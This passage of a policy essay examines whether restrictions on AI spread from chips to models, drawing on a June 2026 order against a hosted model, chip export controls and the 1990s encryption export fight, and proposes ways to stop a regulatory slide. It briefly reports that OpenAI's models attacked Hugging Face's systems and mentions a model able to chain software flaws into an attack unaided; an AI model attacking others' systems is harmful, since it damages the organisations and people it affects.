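The usual argument that one restriction leads to the next is that users move to whatever is still unrestricted. If the government restricts hosted models, users move to open-weight models. If it restricts those, users move to foreign hosts or their own machines, and the government has to restrict chips. This happens only if users do move and regulators respond with further restrictions.

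| Link | Did users move? | Did regulators follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models to open-weight models | A documented case and press reports, but no figures | Not visibly |
| Open-weight models to foreign hosts or private machines | Conjecture, because the US has no general limit | Conjecture |
| Hosts to chips | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Bought chips to rented chips | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, after about three years |

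In the documented case, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model in July because safeguards on hosted models, rather than a government order, blocked analysis of the attack on its systems. After the June order, Kahn reported that more American companies were talking about running open models themselves. OpenRouter's August figure of 60 percent for open-weight models doesn't establish that the order caused a shift to them, because low prices could explain the figure and a single month can't show a change.

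*Fable in Shackles*, written for investors while Fable 5 was offline, predicted that foreign customers would turn to local developers such as France's Mistral, even for weaker models, because the customers could control the weights. It also predicted that cybersecurity and biology companies would host their own models if they couldn't get into a vetted-access programme. Both predictions are reasonable, but the essay gives no data on customers who had switched.

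The same essay gives a reason to expect less displacement later. Chinese developers need revenue and may stop publishing their best models, as Alibaba has started to do. Users who leave a restricted hosted model would then have a weaker substitute. They might make up some of the difference by running it more times on each task, which takes more computing power. Restrictions on models could therefore increase demand for chips, though there is no sign yet that the June order did.

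Regulators turned to open-weight models soon after June, but apparently not because former Fable 5 users had moved to them. US officials began discussing measures against Chinese models when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American companies complained about distillation.

The United States has no general limit on open weights, so nobody can observe what one would do. An attacker with about $8,000 could easily move to a private machine, and some probably would. It is much less certain that regulators would respond with chip controls. The attacker's eight H100s come to only about 1 percent of the BIS threshold for rented chips. To cover them, BIS would have to lower that threshold drastically and extend the rule to customers with no connection to China.

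When Chinese buyers could no longer buy certain chips, they rented them abroad until BIS extended its licensing to the rentals. This is the clearest case of displacement, but the buyers moved from one way of getting chips to another, not from models to chips.

### Does the record support the prediction?

The dates fit poorly with the usual account of how one restriction leads to the next. The US government restricted chips in 2022, wrote a rule on unpublished model weights in January 2025 and restricted a hosted model in June 2026, so if anything, restrictions spread from chips towards models.

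Chip controls are the best evidence that restrictions grow. BIS kept extending them as Nvidia and its customers found ways around them, which fits Volokh's account of how laws expand when people evade them. But trade policy and a change of president also led the government to loosen the controls. For example, it approved H200 sales and abandoned the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review.

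The June letter is the best evidence that a tool for restricting chips can spread to models. BIS had already used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein points out, and its officials knew how to send one without a public rule-making. They had the power to send such letters before the AI chip controls, so those controls mainly gave them practice. Now that they have used a letter to restrict a model, they could do it again more easily, especially since no court has ruled that they may not.

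Later events count against the prediction. Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days. Officials did not restrict GPT-5.5 or any other comparable model, though that was the easiest next step and the one the similarity experiment would lead us to expect. In November BIS deleted the unenforced control on weights. The government excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems but did not impose a general ban on Chinese open-weight models.

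Part of the explanation may be that the June order was economically damaging. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Officials who see one restriction go badly may be less inclined to impose another, so restricting one point can also make restricting the next less likely.

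Six months is a short time, though, and one case in which nothing happened can't refute a prediction about probabilities. Formal orders may also be the wrong thing to count, since developers may delay their models because of supposedly voluntary reviews. If the June order had a lasting effect on other developers, it is more likely to appear in such delays than in orders published in the Federal Register.

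### What happened with encryption?

The closest precedent is the American attempt to control encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The National Security Agency strongly influenced licensing decisions because it didn't want foreigners to have codes it couldn't break.

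In practice, officials readily approved mass-market software only if it used keys of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

40 bits: 2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

56 bits: 2^56 ≈ 72,000 trillion keys

Netscape therefore made a version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the weak version in eight days with computers at his workplace.

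The government had trouble containing the strong software too. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could export. Volunteers in Europe later obtained a newer version legally by scanning its printed source code.

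Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech. Appeals judges ruled for him in 1999, in an opinion the court later withdrew. They stressed that their decision was narrow. They relied on cryptographers' use of source code to explain ideas to one another, and said they were not deciding that all software is expressive.

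Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code, but would need a licence to export it electronically. He sued, and lost in 1998 when a district judge ruled that the code was mainly functional. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left the government room to regulate what the code does. The export rules had changed by then, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

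The export controls on encryption led officials to seek more control over it. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government recover the keys. Few people bought it. In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, supported requiring encryption inside the United States to allow government access, and the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill to impose that requirement. The bill would have extended the restrictions from exports to domestic use, but Congress didn't pass it.

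Instead, the government retreated in stages:

1. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, and allowed exports of 56-bit products if the company promised to build in a way of recovering keys.
2. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let banks and some other businesses abroad have stronger ones.
3. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. People could publish source code online if they notified the government.

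The lawsuits were only part of the reason. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that had helped Bernstein, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. It tried about 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The following year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the US. US software companies were losing sales to these foreign products, and banks and online shops needed stronger encryption.

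Even the abandoned rules did harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using leftover export-strength keys from the 1990s.

### How far does the comparison hold for weights?

The encryption controls resemble a ban on publishing open weights. Officials tried to stop people from copying a file, foreign developers offered substitutes, and a fixed technical threshold became outdated within a few years. American businesses that relied on the technology organised against the controls.

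But a good programmer could write strong encryption from a textbook and run it on any computer. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and needs expensive chips to run, so a government has more places to act and fewer suppliers to worry about. The comparison is also poor for hosted models such as Fable 5, which nobody could have rebuilt from a scanned book.

The legal comparison is also weaker. Bernstein and Junger won because people read and write source code to exchange ideas, and people can't read a trillion weights that way. Strong encryption mainly protects its user, and its downside was that spies and police could read less. But a model that helped someone make a pathogen could contribute directly to many deaths, and a court would probably treat that harm as more serious.

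Encryption is therefore a good guide to what would happen if the US banned publishing models that foreign developers already match, but a much weaker guide for models well ahead of anything available elsewhere.

### What stops a slide?

Lutnick gave no reason for the June order, so later officials can supply their own. Volokh describes the same problem with red-light cameras. Some people will conclude from them that the government may photograph lawbreakers, and others that it may record everyone in public. A written reason, such as the model's ability to chain flaws into a working attack without human help, would make the order harder to cite as grounds for restricting a weaker model. Writing "this is not a precedent" would help less, since people who want to go further can ignore it.

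If a restriction has an expiry date, its supporters have to win the vote again to keep it. In the voting example above, opponents can't repeal the strict ban because they have only 50 percent and need 55. If the ban expired, its supporters would need 55 percent to bring it back, and they also have only 50. They could still pass the weak ban and start again, so an expiry date slows the move to a strict ban without changing anyone's preferences. Lutnick's order had no expiry date.

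Court review can help moderate rules pass as well as stop extreme ones. Volokh argues that if courts would strike down a total gun ban, gun owners have less reason to fight registration. Similarly, an open-weight developer might accept mandatory testing more readily if the statute exempted models below a stated capability level from licensing and let the developer enforce that exemption in court. The June order offered much weaker protection, because Congress has limited court review of export decisions.

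Requiring equal application is a less certain way to keep restrictions from spreading. It stops a president from singling out a company he dislikes, and it gives every large developer a reason to oppose a bad rule. But if officials must treat similar models alike, a restriction on one becomes a restriction on all of them. Volokh counts equality rules among the causes of slippery slopes for this reason. An equal-application requirement therefore needs to come with a narrow definition of what the restriction covers.

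Lawmakers can also keep the next step difficult. Volokh suggests that a town worried about face recognition could buy cameras that don't work with it. For AI, an outside company could check customers' identities and tell the host only that each one is a real person who hasn't been banned. The host would then have no list of nationalities that could be used to carry out a later order.

### The slide that starts with doing nothing

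In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid, and no law required it to test the product for safety. Congress had been arguing about a stronger drug law since 1933. In 1938 it passed one that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Most people now consider that law an improvement, so a rule that follows a disaster isn't always bad. But lawmakers who act in a hurry tend to use whatever proposal is ready. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, and many members later said they had not had time to read it.

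AI has not had a disaster on that scale. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, senators discussed a power to block releases, and Sanders and Casar proposed their pause and ban. The timing suggests that incidents increase demand for strict rules, though Amodei had asked for a blocking power before the attack. None of the proposals has become law.

Volokh's 2002 draft of his article raises the possibility that a slope is slippery on both sides. He notes that we accept police departments even though some have ended up serving police states, because having no police is also dangerous. For AI, the two risks can go into one sum. Let *d* be the chance of a disaster, *h* the chance that a disaster leads to a harsh law, and *s* the chance that lawmakers slide into a harsh law without one:

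chance of a harsh law = *d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *s*

Suppose, with made-up figures, that *d* is 20 percent, *h* is 80 percent and *s* is 5 percent if the government sets no limits. The chance of a harsh law is then 0.16 + 0.04 = 20 percent. A modest rule that halves the chance of a disaster but raises *s* to 12 percent would bring the total to 0.08 + 0.108, or about 19 percent. The rule would reduce the chance of a harsh law as long as *s* stayed below about 13 percent. It would also prevent some disasters, which matters more than avoiding the law that might follow them.

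Walton's loss of control fits this side of the slope better than the other, because a government can withdraw a restriction but can't recall published weights. The calculation changes for a rule that does little to prevent disasters. For example, a ban on American companies using Chinese models would hardly affect attackers, so *d* would stay about the same, and any increase in *s* would be a harm with no offsetting benefit.
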